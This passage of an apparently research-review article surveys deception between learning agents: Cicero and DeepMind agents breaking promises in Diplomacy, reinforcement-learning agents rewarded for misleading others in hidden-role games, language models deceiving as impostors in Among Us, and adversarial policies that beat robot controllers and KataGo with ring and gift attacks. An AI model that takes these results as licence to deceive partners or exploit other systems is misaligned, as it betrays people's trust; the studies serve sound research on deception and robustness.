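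Kramár and colleagues note that human players also sometimes keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game. The agents' behaviour also supports the prediction that the rate of deception depends on the stakes. Frequent cheating worked very well against trusting partners, but once partners retaliated, the most successful cheat broke only two or three contracts in a thousand.

The punishers were less stable. Punishing a cheat reduces the punisher's chance of winning, while the other players benefit from the cheat's decline without sharing the loss. An agent that learned only from its own results might therefore stop punishing, or start cheating late in the game. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishers is close to an equilibrium but not in one. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or reputations that carry over from game to game, might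 be necessary to keep agents honest. They did not let the agents' neural networks continue to learn, so the experiment shows what the best cheat would do against a fixed defence rather than how cheating and defence would change in response to each other.

### Doubting an offer before anyone breaks it

Cicero defended itself against false promises by estimating how much a player's messages raised the likelihood of a move, then checking whether that player would gain by doing something else. It did this rather than classify messages as true or false. Suppose that, based on a conversation, England seems nine times as likely to withdraw as to attack. If attacking is worth *D* more to England than withdrawing, the formula lowers the odds of withdrawal from 9 to 9e<sup>−*D*/λ</sup>. The odds are even when *D* is about 2.2λ, and above that Cicero predicts that England will break its promise.

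Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a position in which Cicero, playing France, proposes that it and England stop fighting. If England agrees and offers to pull back, Cicero predicts an 85 per cent chance that it will and moves its own fleet away. If England replies that it can't trust Cicero, Cicero predicts an attack, sends its fleet against Edinburgh and leaves its armies on the coast to defend. If England agrees on condition that France give up two important positions, Cicero moves the fleet but keeps its armies in place, because leaving would make it too vulnerable. The researchers used a larger λ to predict other players' moves than to choose Cicero's own, so conversations had more influence on its predictions than on its decisions.

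People seem to find lies hard to detect. In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues studied, players identified only five of the 45 lies that other people told them. They suspected 7.1 per cent of human messages, and marking messages at random at that rate would have caught about three lies. Peskov and colleagues report that a model using the conversation and the balance of power between the players predicted lies nearly as well as human players did, although human performance may be a low standard.

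*Should I Trust You?* (2025) tests a method for detecting deceptive offers in Diplomacy with counterfactual reinforcement learning, which generally means estimating what would have followed from different actions. The aim is to help ordinary players notice when an offer is too good to be true, as skilled players already do. This method has an advantage over looking for suspicious wording, because a liar can easily learn to phrase a false promise like a true one but can't so easily hide that the position on the board gives it a strong reason to break that promise. A warning based on incentives will still raise false alarms, since many players keep promises they could gain by breaking.

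### Did distrust keep the lies rare?

Deception was infrequent in all of these games. In the theory of stable deception, the receivers' response limits lying, but Cicero rarely deceived for a different reason. Its researchers trained it on human messages, taught it to match its words to its plans, and filtered what it wrote. Cicero could adjust its plan after a hostile reply, but its network did not learn from one game to the next that people had stopped believing it.

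The human players adapted to Cicero. They became better at recognising it as a game went on, and players who had met it before were better at this than newcomers. They also resisted its suggestions. Proposals for moves that a player had not planned succeeded 21 per cent of the time when they came from another person, but 11 per cent when they came from Cicero. Cicero broke its commitments no more often than people did, so its record did not justify this resistance. Players may have distrusted it because it was a machine, or because it was usually winning, since it won 20 of the 24 games.

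Human players also marked 5.3 per cent of their messages to Cicero as lies, against 2.0 per cent of their messages to one another, although the flagged rate of broken commitments was no higher towards Cicero than towards people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that the players expected Cicero not to hold grudges. If so, they responded to the absence of punishment much as DeepMind's cheating agents did. But some people may feel less guilty about lying to a program. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it did not vary how Cicero reacted to betrayal.

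Sources also disagree about whether occasional lies would have made Cicero stronger. The LessWrong essay argues that a player who sometimes deceives will do better than one who never does. But Andrew Goff, an expert player who worked with Meta's team, said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Cicero played better when it did not lie. Neither cites published figures from games in which only Cicero's honesty changed. The nearest measurement is the DeepMind cheat's advantage of 1.0 to 1.7 per cent, which suggests that honesty makes little difference either way against opponents who retaliate.

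Goff also found that telling a player outright that it was about to attack did not hurt Cicero. A player under attack has no reason to believe what the attacker says about its moves, so a lie would have gained Cicero nothing. Allies are more likely to believe a lie, but they can withdraw their help once they discover it.

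## Does deception push agents towards deeper mind-reading?

Cicero screened its messages by predicting how the other players would respond to them. Under arms-race theory, such mind-reading should increase along with deception, because deceiver and victim each gain by predicting the other a little better.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. People use it at different depths. A card player can think about what her opponent holds, what he thinks she holds, or what he thinks she believes about his cards. According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, social intelligence evolved because it helped individuals deceive and manipulate one another. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) tested whether deeper reasoning gives such an advantage. In their simulations, as in most work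 on this question, the researchers decided how deeply each agent could reason. Such studies can show how much deeper reasoning helps, but not whether agents would learn it.

### Levels in the hiding game

Suppose the hider in the two-place hiding game usually hides on the left. A seeker who notices this searches the left. A hider who expects the seeker to search there hides on the right, and so on, with the player at each level choosing the best reply to the level below.

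| Level | Player | Expects | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hider | Nothing in particular | Left |
| 1 | Seeker | Hider on the left | Left |
| 2 | Hider | Seeker on the left | Right |
| 3 | Seeker | Hider on the right | Right |
| 4 | Hider | Seeker on the right | Left |

At level 4 the hider acts as she did at level 0, and the actions repeat every four levels. A deeper player wins if she is exactly one level ahead, but a level-3 seeker loses to a level-0 hider because he expects a trick she hasn't thought of. In general, a seeker at level *s* finds a hider at level *h* if *s* − *h* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and misses her if the remainder is 3. Every level does equally well against a hider who chooses at random.

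Selection acts on what players do, and a level-4 hider does the same thing as a level-0 hider, so selection can't separate them by behaviour alone. If thinking takes any time or energy, the level-0 hider does slightly better. An arms race towards deeper reasoning would therefore stall in this game, and simple hiders would return.

Players who do not reason about each other at all could also produce the whole sequence. The gradient learners in the earlier analysis of this game cycle through the same choices in the same order, although each only adjusts a number in response to its recent payoffs. To show that reasoning is getting deeper, an experiment needs either a game in which deeper levels call for different actions or opponents whose level the experimenter knows.

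### Deceivers and investigators

*An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) presents the model closest to the race that the theory predicts. In its Evolutionary Deception Game, agents with different levels of theory of mind either deceive or investigate deception. The dominant strategy changed in a cycle, and investigators had to be one level above deceivers to dominate them, much as the seeker has to be one level above the hider. A higher level affected deceivers and investigators differently. Which strategies came to dominate also depended on population size and on how agents learned from one another.

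The model included the levels from the start. Deeper strategies could become more common, but no agent learned on its own to reason one level deeper. The same is true of the model in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025), which represents an agent's depth as a whole number *k*, with *k* = 0 for agents that act on ingrained beliefs. Selection in such models resembles a contest between species that already differ in intelligence.

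Deeper mind-reading also has to bring benefits that outweigh its drawbacks. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2020) models the ability to deceive as evolving together with individuals' preferences. Greater cognition carries a penalty, but in some encounters it lets individuals deceive less sophisticated opponents about their preferences and intentions. Under some additional assumptions, an efficient group outcome is stable only if the gain from deviating from it is smaller than the effective cost of deception. Otherwise, someone will benefit from exploiting the others.

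### How a buyer hides what it wants

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, show how deception and doubt can appear one level of mind-reading apart. A seller watches a buyer walk to either an apple or an orange and eat it. The seller then sets prices for another apple and another orange, and the buyer buys one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. The buyer loses one point for each step walked.

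Suppose the apple is one step away and the orange nine, and the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. A buyer that ignores the seller fetches the orange, for a net gain of 0.5. The seller infers that the orange is worth at least 9 to this buyer and charges just under 9, so the buyer gains about another 0.5 by buying it. If the buyer fetches the apple instead, it loses 0.5, but a trusting seller then believes that this buyer values the apple at more than 1 and prices both fruits at roughly 5. The buyer can then buy the orange for a gain of about 4.5, which brings its total to about 4, compared with about 1 without the deception. This calculation assumes that buyers always take the better option, while those in the simulation sometimes choose the worse one.

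Alon and colleagues number the layers of reasoning one lower than the levels of the hiding game.

| Order of theory of mind | Player | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Buyer | Takes the fruit that is worth more after the walk |
| 0 | Seller | Infers the buyer's values from this choice and sets prices to match |
| 1 | Buyer | Takes a nearby fruit it does not want, to make the other cheaper |
| 2 | Seller | Ignores the choice of a very near fruit, but takes a long walk as strong evidence |
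| 3 | Buyer | Has little room for new tricks and acts much like the buyer of order 1 |

One measure of the seller's scepticism is how much the buyer's choice changes the seller's beliefs. If a buyer of the simplest kind walks eight steps for an apple, the apple must be worth between 8 and 10 to that buyer, instead of anywhere between 0 and 10. This cuts the range to a fifth, a change of log<sub>2</sub> 5, or about 2.3 bits. When the sceptical seller ignores a choice, the change is zero. Mutual information separately measures how much the buyer's choices reveal about its values. The first-order buyer lowers this mutual information considerably, and the third-order buyer can hardly lower it any further.

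Deception and doubt both arose because the agents pursued points while modelling the order just below their own. Nobody rewarded either behaviour in itself. But the researchers supplied those models, and the buyer and seller met only once, so neither could learn from experience that the other was cleverer than it had assumed.

### When more depth stops paying

The third-order buyer gains little because the seller's defence leaves little to exploit. De Weerd and colleagues found a similar limit in four zero-sum games. Three were versions of rock-paper-scissors. The fourth was Limited Bidding, in which each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and bids one in each of five rounds. The higher token wins the round, and players can use each token only once.

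Their agents were more flexible than the ones in the buying game. An agent without theory of mind predicts its opponent from her past behaviour. A first-order agent can also ask what it would do in her place, and a second-order agent can assume that she is doing the same to it. The agent checks each prediction against what the opponent does and follows the ones that prove accurate. An agent capable of deeper reasoning can therefore use simpler reasoning against a simple opponent, unlike the level-3 seeker, who does worse because he reasons too deeply.

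De Weerd and colleagues report that in the game Limited Bidding, first-order agents clearly beat agents without theory of mind, and second-order agents clearly beat first-order agents. Third-order agents scored close to zero against second-order agents, and fourth-order theory of mind helped only under specific circumstances. Each comparison used 6.5 million simulated games.

The limit may arise because rock-paper-scissors has only three actions, so the levels repeat every three steps. The researchers therefore included a version with five actions in which each action loses to exactly one other, so the levels repeat every five steps. The pattern was the same in all four games, which suggests that the number of actions is not the main cause. A second-order agent already switches between three ways of predicting its opponent, which may make it hard to predict.

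Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, argue that mind-reading can stay shallow even if greater depth requires no extra brain tissue or energy. In their evolutionary model, highly sophisticated agents lack the information to exploit less sophisticated ones fully, and cooperation favours lower levels of sophistication. The amount of computation required also limits depth. According to Alon and colleagues, an agent of order *k* that considers *M* types of opponent has to solve *M*<sup>*k*</sup> planning problems. With ten types, that is 100 problems at the second order and 1,000 at the third.

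Mind-reading that goes too deep can also do harm. A second-order seller in the buying game always assumes it faces a first-order buyer, so it distrusts honest buyers. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* describes simulated agents that came to believe an innocent partner was tricking them and lost reward as a result.

These results suggest a short arms race, in which deeper reasoning spreads for one or two steps and then stops. They support the Machiavellian hypothesis only in part, because agents that play rock-paper-scissors compete but send no signals that could be false. Victims of deception may also have a simpler defence than deeper reasoning. An agent cannot correctly infer the intentions of one that reasons more deeply than itself, but *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024)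 proposes that it can still notice when a partner's behaviour looks abnormal. A receiver that becomes wary of anything unusual resists deception without reasoning as deeply as the deceiver, so better deception would no longer lead to deeper mind-reading.

### Paying an agent to mislead

In hidden-role games, players have to work out who is on their side. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) used reinforcement learning to train agents for such a game. Four blue soldiers know where a general is and try to drag him to the edge of the map, which takes more than one of them. A red soldier tries to find the general and shoot him, and a green lumberjack earns points by harvesting trees. Only red can see which team the others belong to. The players cannot talk, so blue and green must work out which team each player is on from how they move and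 shoot.

In half of the eight training runs, red received a bonus for actions that would mislead the others about its role. For each action, the program estimated

ρ = (chance that a red player would do this) / (chance that the observer expects this player to do it).

By Bayes' rule, seeing the action multiplies the observer's belief that the player is red by ρ, and the bonus was −ln ρ before scaling. Suppose a red player would shoot 60 per cent of the time in some situation, while an observer who doesn't know the player's role expects a shot 20 per cent of the time. Shooting would triple the observer's suspicion, and red would lose ln 3, or about 1.1. If red would walk towards a tree 5 per cent of the time and the observer expects this 20 per cent of the time, doing so would divide the suspicion by four, and red would receive ln 4, or about 1.4.

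Calculating ρ requires an estimate of what others would infer from red's actions. Aitchison and colleagues limited this to second-order theory of mind, citing the diminishing returns that de Weerd and colleagues had found. A separate network made the estimates during training, and the finished agent played without it. The researchers therefore partly engineered the deception and entirely determined how deep the mind-reading went.

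By the end of training, blue players assigned an average probability of 0.62 to other players' true roles when red earned the bonus, and 0.71 when it did not. The researchers calculate that guessing from team sizes alone would score 0.66, and conclude that deceived players did worse than if they had not watched the game. But with four runs in each group, the margins of error are about 0.08 and 0.07, so the difference between the groups is uncertain, and the comparison with guessing is even less certain.

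The bonus raised red's average score from −8.7 to −7.2. A loss counts as −10, a win as 10 and a game that runs out of time as 5, so red still lost more than four games in five. Blue learned a winning strategy more slowly against deceptive opponents but ended up just as strong. The network that guessed roles was separate from the one that chose blue's actions, which may be one reason worse guesses did blue so little harm.

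Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was less useful to red than they had expected, or too hard to discover. The green player, which never received a bonus, became increasingly deceptive. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had begun to imitate green, so green had to avoid looking green to keep blue from attacking it. If so, the adaptation came from a bystander, which theories of two-sided arms races leave out.

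The prediction is that blue should have become better at reading roles in response to red's deception. Blue's lower accuracy does not refute this, since blue also faced a harder task. A fair test would match blue players from both groups against the same red opponents and compare their guesses. The researchers mixed opponents from all eight runs when they measured scores, but they took the accuracy of the guesses from training.

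### Crewmates and an impostor

*Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) offered no reward for deception itself. Four "Crewmates" collect fuel cells while one "Impostor" tries to stop them by freezing them with a short-range beam. The Impostor knows everyone's role, but each Crewmate knows only their own. All active players move to a separate room to vote if a Crewmate outside the beam's range sees it fired, or after 200 steps without a vote. They can change their votes for 25 steps while watching how the others vote, and anyone with at least half of the final votes goes to jail.

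Kopparapu and colleagues ran the same training ten times from different random starting points, for a billion steps each. Crewmates won mostly by voting out the Impostor in three runs and mostly by collecting fuel in two. In the other five, the Impostor won by freezing them. Once one side won quickly, the other had too little successful experience to learn a counter-strategy. The researchers stress that these outcomes are states in which learning got stuck, not Nash equilibria.

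Some behaviour suggests that the agents were reading one another. In the runs that Crewmates won by collecting fuel, they worked in pairs, and partners tended to vote alike. In some runs, the Impostor froze only isolated Crewmates, which left no witnesses. In one recorded game, it tried to freeze a Crewmate and missed, and the group then wrongly jailed that Crewmate. In the next round, the Impostor's new target immediately voted against it, and the Crewmates won. The Impostor had also voted against other players in that round, but one game isn't enough to tell whether it used such votes to mislead.

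Another experiment comes close to testing the prediction. The agents described so far had extra training in guessing roles, in which the program compared their guesses with the true roles. When the researchers trained ordinary agents without it, the Impostor won by freezing in all ten runs. Better mind-reading therefore seems to have helped the Crewmates, as the theory suggests. But the agents trained to guess roles also had a better way of estimating future reward during training, which may explain part of the difference. The theory also predicts that Impostors will deceive more elaborately against Crewmates who read them better, but the researchers did not measure this.

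Kopparapu and colleagues tracked how accurately Crewmates guessed the roles. In the runs that Crewmates went on to win, their guesses improved early. By the end of training, they were about equally accurate in all three kinds of run, which the researchers suggest is because the Impostor had also improved. This would be a case of deception and mind-reading growing together if Crewmates from early in training could no longer identify Impostors from late in training. The researchers saved agents throughout training, but report games only between agents from the same stage. Even a positive result would concern only how well Crewmates recognise an Impostor, which takes a single layer of inference. It wouldn't show that the Impostor had learned to reason about what Crewmates believed.

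### Has depth grown through learning?

None of these experiments shows an agent learning to reason one layer deeper. The simulations assign the layers, and the hidden-role games measure whether agents guess roles correctly or win. Newer work on language models, which also play hidden-role games, has the same problem. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) points out that recent studies, including one that trains models through self-play, test whether strategic reasoning appears but do not isolate the mechanism behind it. A model could appear to reason about beliefs while only extrapolating from patterns in past moves. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) adds that building recursive reasoning into language models is still hard because their inner workings are opaque.

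Some animals appear to become more cunning with experience. Alon and colleagues cite experiments in which birds of the crow family used tricks to protect their hidden food from onlookers, but only if they had stolen food themselves. Researchers disagree about whether such birds think about what others know. De Weerd and colleagues note that critics attribute similar behaviour to earlier experience combined with simple mechanisms such as stress.

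The clearest evidence that depth of reasoning adapts to an opponent comes from people. Top, de Weerd and colleagues describe the Mod game in *Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game*. Players choose positions on a circle at the same time and score a point for each player they are exactly one step ahead of. With many positions, each level of reasoning leads to a different choice, so a player's moves reveal much more about her depth than a choice between left and right does in the hiding game. *Socially smart software agents entice people to use higher order* reports that people adjusted their depth to that of a software opponent. When they knew they were facing second- or third-order agents, they reasoned at up to the fourth order and scored better as a result.

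Top and colleagues added a stage in which one player announces a move before both choose, and may lie about it. Cooperation was faster and earned more points, but players mostly lied. They usually reasoned no deeper than the second order. The two experiments differed in more than the chance to lie, so they don't show that lying makes people reason less deeply. But the chance to deceive was evidently not enough to make them reason as deeply as they could against a software agent they knew to be a deep reasoner.

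## Which side of the race wins?

An arms race can leave one side well ahead of the other. Under the life-dinner principle of Dawkins and Krebs, the side with more to lose should get ahead, so rabbits should gain speed faster than the foxes that chase them.

Dawkins later proposed the rare-enemy principle, which has the opposite implication. It holds that a species hardly evolves in response to an enemy its members seldom meet. If there are a thousand rabbits for every fox, most rabbits die of something else and extra speed helps them little, but every fox still has to catch rabbits to live.

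### When prey stay ahead

McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put both principles into one model. Each predator attacks randomly chosen prey *a* times per unit of time, and a share *p* of attacks succeed. There are *N*<sub>x</sub> prey and *N*<sub>y</sub> predators, and these numbers stay constant because offspring immediately replace the dead. Prey die of other causes at a rate μ<sub>x</sub>, so their total death rate is

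μ<sub>x</sub> + *apN*<sub>y</sub>/*N*<sub>x</sub>.

Predators die of other causes at a rate μ<sub>y</sub>, and of hunger at a rate that rises as fewer hunts succeed. Their total death rate is

μ<sub>y</sub> + *b*/(*ap*),

where a small *b* means that they can survive many failed hunts. Fitness is proportional to average lifespan, which is 1 divided by the death rate. McLean and colleagues measure selection by how much a small change in *p* would lengthen an individual's life compared with the average for its species. Selection is stronger on prey than on predators if

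*b* < (*ap*)² (*N*<sub>y</sub>/*N*<sub>x</sub>) (μ<sub>y</sub>/μ<sub>x</sub>).

Selection is stronger on the side for which the contest causes a larger share of deaths. Suppose *a*, μ<sub>x</sub> and μ<sub>y</sub> are all 1, half of attacks succeed, and *b* is 0.1. With equal numbers of predators and prey, predators cause a third of prey deaths and hunger causes a sixth of predator deaths, so selection on prey is twice as strong. With ten prey to every predator, predators cause one prey death in 21, and selection on predators is three and a half times as strong. Selection is equally strong on both sides at two and a half prey per predator.

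If the contest causes every death on both sides, selection is equally strong on both, however well predators cope with hunger. A rabbit loses more than its predator in a single chase, but that alone therefore does not make selection on rabbits stronger.

In a second model, running speed varies within each species, the faster animal wins, and both species evolve. The two species often ended up gaining speed at the same rate, with a constant gap between them. Prey were ahead when predators were fairly numerous and could survive many failures, while predators were ahead when prey greatly outnumbered them. Predators could end up winning nearly every chase, because selection on prey can stay weak when prey are abundant, even though each attack is fatal. Prey never got that far ahead, because predators that almost always fail are under strong selection to improve.

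The models leave out any penalty for being fast, changes in population size, and predators that pick out weak prey. They do fit food-web research, which McLean and colleagues cite as evidence that traits for catching food typically evolve faster than traits for avoiding capture. McLean and colleagues conclude that the life-dinner principle holds only if all else is equal, but prey usually outnumber their predators.

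### Rare enemies in training

A learning agent also improves only against the opponents it meets. If it plays a share *q* of its games against one opponent, a gain in its win rate against that opponent raises its overall win rate by only *q* times that gain. A weakness that shows up in one game in a thousand lowers the overall win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Training will favour any change that gains more than this elsewhere, even if it makes the weakness worse.

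The life-dinner principle is harder to apply to reinforcement learning. In Go, a win is worth the same to both players. Multiplying one player's reward for winning and penalty for losing by ten would not change its best policy. The stakes matter only if the agent can also gain or lose something outside the contest, just as they would not matter to an animal that could die of nothing else.

An attacker that trains against a single opponent loses only to that opponent during training. If the opponent trained only against copies of itself, it never lost to the attacker during its own training, so in McLean and colleagues' terms, all the selection is on the attacker. The attacker should then win if the opponent has a weakness that the attacker can find.

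### Winning by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested this on the simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained through self-play. In the game "You Shall Not Pass", a human-shaped runner has to cross a line and a blocker has to stop it. The other games were a penalty shoot-out, sumo wrestling between human-shaped robots, and sumo wrestling between four-legged ones. The researchers stopped training the original robots and used reinforcement learning to train new opponents against them, rewarding the opponents only for winning. The original robots had trained for at least 680 million time steps, and the new opponents trained for 20 million.

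The attacker, playing the blocker in "You Shall Not Pass", never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues ran the same games with a "blind" runner, which received a fixed, typical position for the blocker instead of its real one.

| Blocker | Games won against a runner that sees it | Games won against a blind runner |
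|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Attacker | 86% | 1% at most |

The attacker therefore won by influencing what the runner saw. Watching the blocker helped the runner against normal opponents, but it also let the attacker topple it. This resembles Krebs and Dawkins's account of how sensitivity to others makes an animal open to manipulation. But the attacker exploited a weakness rather than using functional deception, since its body really was where the runner saw it and so gave no false information.

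Strange behaviour alone did not produce this effect. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of games in "You Shall Not Pass" and in sumo, though they won 30 to 50 per cent of penalty shoot-outs. The victims' network activity was also further from normal against an attacker than against an opponent moving at random.

The attacks did not always work. A human-shaped sumo wrestler loses if it falls, so the attackers learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle the kneeling attacker. Against two others, attackers won 62 and 45 per cent of games, fewer than the best normal opponents won. Attackers did poorly against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because a simpler body gives an attacker fewer ways to affect what the victim observes, but these robots may also be harder to topple.

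Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87 per cent to about 10. A runner that practised only against the attacker forgot how to beat normal blockers. One that practised against both did better, but still lost to the normal blocker more often than before (57 per cent of games instead of 48). New attackers trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first attacker had. They won by lying in the runner's path and tripping it, so retraining may have made the runner harder to confuse.

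### The ring that Go programs misjudge

The robots moved less well than people do, so their weaknesses might have reflected limited skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned through self-play, and it searches possible continuations before each move. Search is measured in "visits", and at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is much stronger than any human.

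The attacker could query a copy of KataGo's network to predict its replies, but could not see the network's connection strengths. The researchers trained the attacker against early, weaker versions of KataGo first and moved it to stronger ones as it improved, because an attacker that always loses has little to learn from.

The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. It lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. The researchers then restricted when KataGo could pass, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

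A second attacker, trained with 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo, found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often fell only one move before it lost the ring. The attacker won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million visits, a search that takes over an hour per move on good home equipment.

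The attacker played badly against anyone else. The project's page *Human games* describes how a team member who was a novice at Go beat it convincingly, though the attacker was handicapped because it predicted his moves as if he were KataGo. The results form a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and even a novice beats the attacker. Czarnecki and colleagues had found few cycles among the best players of real games, but they trained none of those players to look for a particular opponent's weakness.

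The rare-enemy principle plausibly explains the weakness. A player who tries for a ring capture without this attacker's precise knowledge of KataGo will usually lose, so copies of KataGo had little reason to try it on one another and seldom had to defend against it. Professionals and amateurs had also used the program for years without exploiting the weakness, as far as Wang and colleagues know. Like box surfing in hide-and-seek, it was discovered only because an agent profited from it.

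People could copy the strategy after seeing it. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat virtually anyone. Other players used ring attacks against several other top programs.

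### Defence and renewed attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way, and later raised this to a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) follows the contest through further attacks and defences. The table includes the earlier results of Wang and colleagues.

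| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Games won by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Ring attack after further training | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. It then needs to capture one in return, but the rules forbid this because the move would repeat an earlier position, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. More search helped KataGo against some attacks. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, reports that the new ring attack of December 2023 won only 27 per cent of games against KataGo at 65,536 visits.

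Tseng and colleagues ran a more systematic contest of nine rounds, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo. In each round the defender trained first, playing 18 per cent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the new defender. Afterwards the researchers tested attackers from all rounds against defenders from all rounds, the kind of time-shift test that Nolfi and Floreano had used on their robots.

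Given at least 16 visits per move, defenders usually beat the attacker they had trained against and all earlier ones. Attackers also did well against defenders from earlier rounds. Escalation should produce this pattern, and neither side went back to losing to opponents it had already learned to beat. The defender's training data still included games from every earlier round, which gave it some help, much like the archive that reduced cycling in the robots, but the attacker had no such archive.

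The improvement was narrow, however. All nine attackers used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. Human players find these differences minor and defend about equally well against all the rings, but each new ring worked against a program that had learned to resist the previous ones. The last attacker won 42 per cent of games against the last defender even at 65,536 visits.

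A stricter test of global progress used an attacker that had never played any of the intermediate defenders. Using less than 5 per cent of the defender's total computation, it won 81 per cent of games against the last defender at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. The original attack had beaten the undefended program almost every time at 4,096 visits. The defender had evidently learned something of general use from the nine rounds, although it needed a lot of search to benefit.

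KataGo's developer suggested that the cause might be its type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and may fail to detect that a large group forms a ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead, which can relate distant points directly. A retrained attacker still beat this program in 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers now suspect that the cause is self-play, which was used to train both programs.

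### Go in 2026

*Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. He started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 18 points. According to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, he had asked for the advantage because he believed that people cannot beat such programs in an even game, and he planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. He won through strong conventional play, so his victory doesn't show whether KataGo can still be beaten with a ring.

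A month later, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user's post on a Chinese news portal, quoted the champion Ke Jie as saying that people can now beat the best programs by pretending to be hopeless at Go. In his account, the player makes messy moves, the program follows along, and it slowly loses even with nine extra stones. This sounds like the ring attack, but the post includes no games and doesn't name the version of any program. Ke also said that the player's apparent innocence fools the program. But KataGo's mistake is about the shape on the board, which both players can see in full, so the player doesn't need to hide any skill. Careful published tests only go up to the May 2024 version.

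### Whether attackers really have the advantage

Tseng and colleagues think the balance in Go favours attackers. The last attacker in the nine-round contest had used only 26 per cent as much computation as the last defender, but nearly all of the defender's computation had gone into first learning Go. Within the nine rounds, attackers used 18 times as much computation as defenders, and each defence took much less than the attack that followed it. The side that had trained last was usually ahead.

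The rarity of ring attacks also explains only part of the defender's trouble. In the nine-round contest, the defender met them in 18 per cent of its games, while the public version of KataGo met them in less than 1 per cent. Yet at 65,536 visits, the best attackers still won 42 per cent of games against the nine-round defender, compared with 56 per cent against the public version. The comparison is rough, because the two programs trained in different ways and faced different attackers. Still, if rarity were the whole problem, so much more practice should have come closer to solving it. The defenders seem to have learned to handle particular rings rather than the general rule for when a ring is in danger, a rule that people pick up quickly.

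The first attacks on the robots and on KataGo were not arms races, because the victims could not adapt. They correspond to Nolfi and Floreano's control experiment, in which newly evolved robots usually beat a fixed opponent. The later rounds were closer to a race, but each side stayed fixed while the other learned, and the researchers decided when to switch. Predators and prey, by contrast, evolve at the same time, which is how a constant gap can form between them in McLean and colleagues' second model.

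None of these experiments varied what each side stood to lose, so they don't test the life-dinner principle. In a direct test, attacker and defender would learn at the same time, and both would have another source of reward, as a rabbit has grazing. The experimenter could then vary the stakes separately from how often the two met. Tseng and colleagues suggest a practical defence that would be a step in this direction, a Go program that keeps learning while someone is trying to exploit it. AlphaStar's main agents already trained alongside exploiters that were learning to beat them, but the exploiters' only task was to attack, so they had nothing else to lose.

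## Do language-model agents follow the same course when they compete?

The poker and Stratego programs began training without knowing how to bluff, so they must have learned it by playing. A language model has already learned from human writing, including accounts of negotiations, frauds and card games. If it lies more after a few rounds of competition, it may have learned from those rounds that lying works, or it may only be imitating what people do in such situations.

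Language models need very little prompting to deceive. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) gave off-the-shelf models the rules of the computer game of that name, in which a few hidden impostors kill crewmates and try to avoid being voted out. The models received no examples or advice on how to deceive, but as impostors they came up with the kinds of deception human players use. This deception could still start an arms race, but to demonstrate one, an experiment would have to show that one side changed because the other did.

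### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

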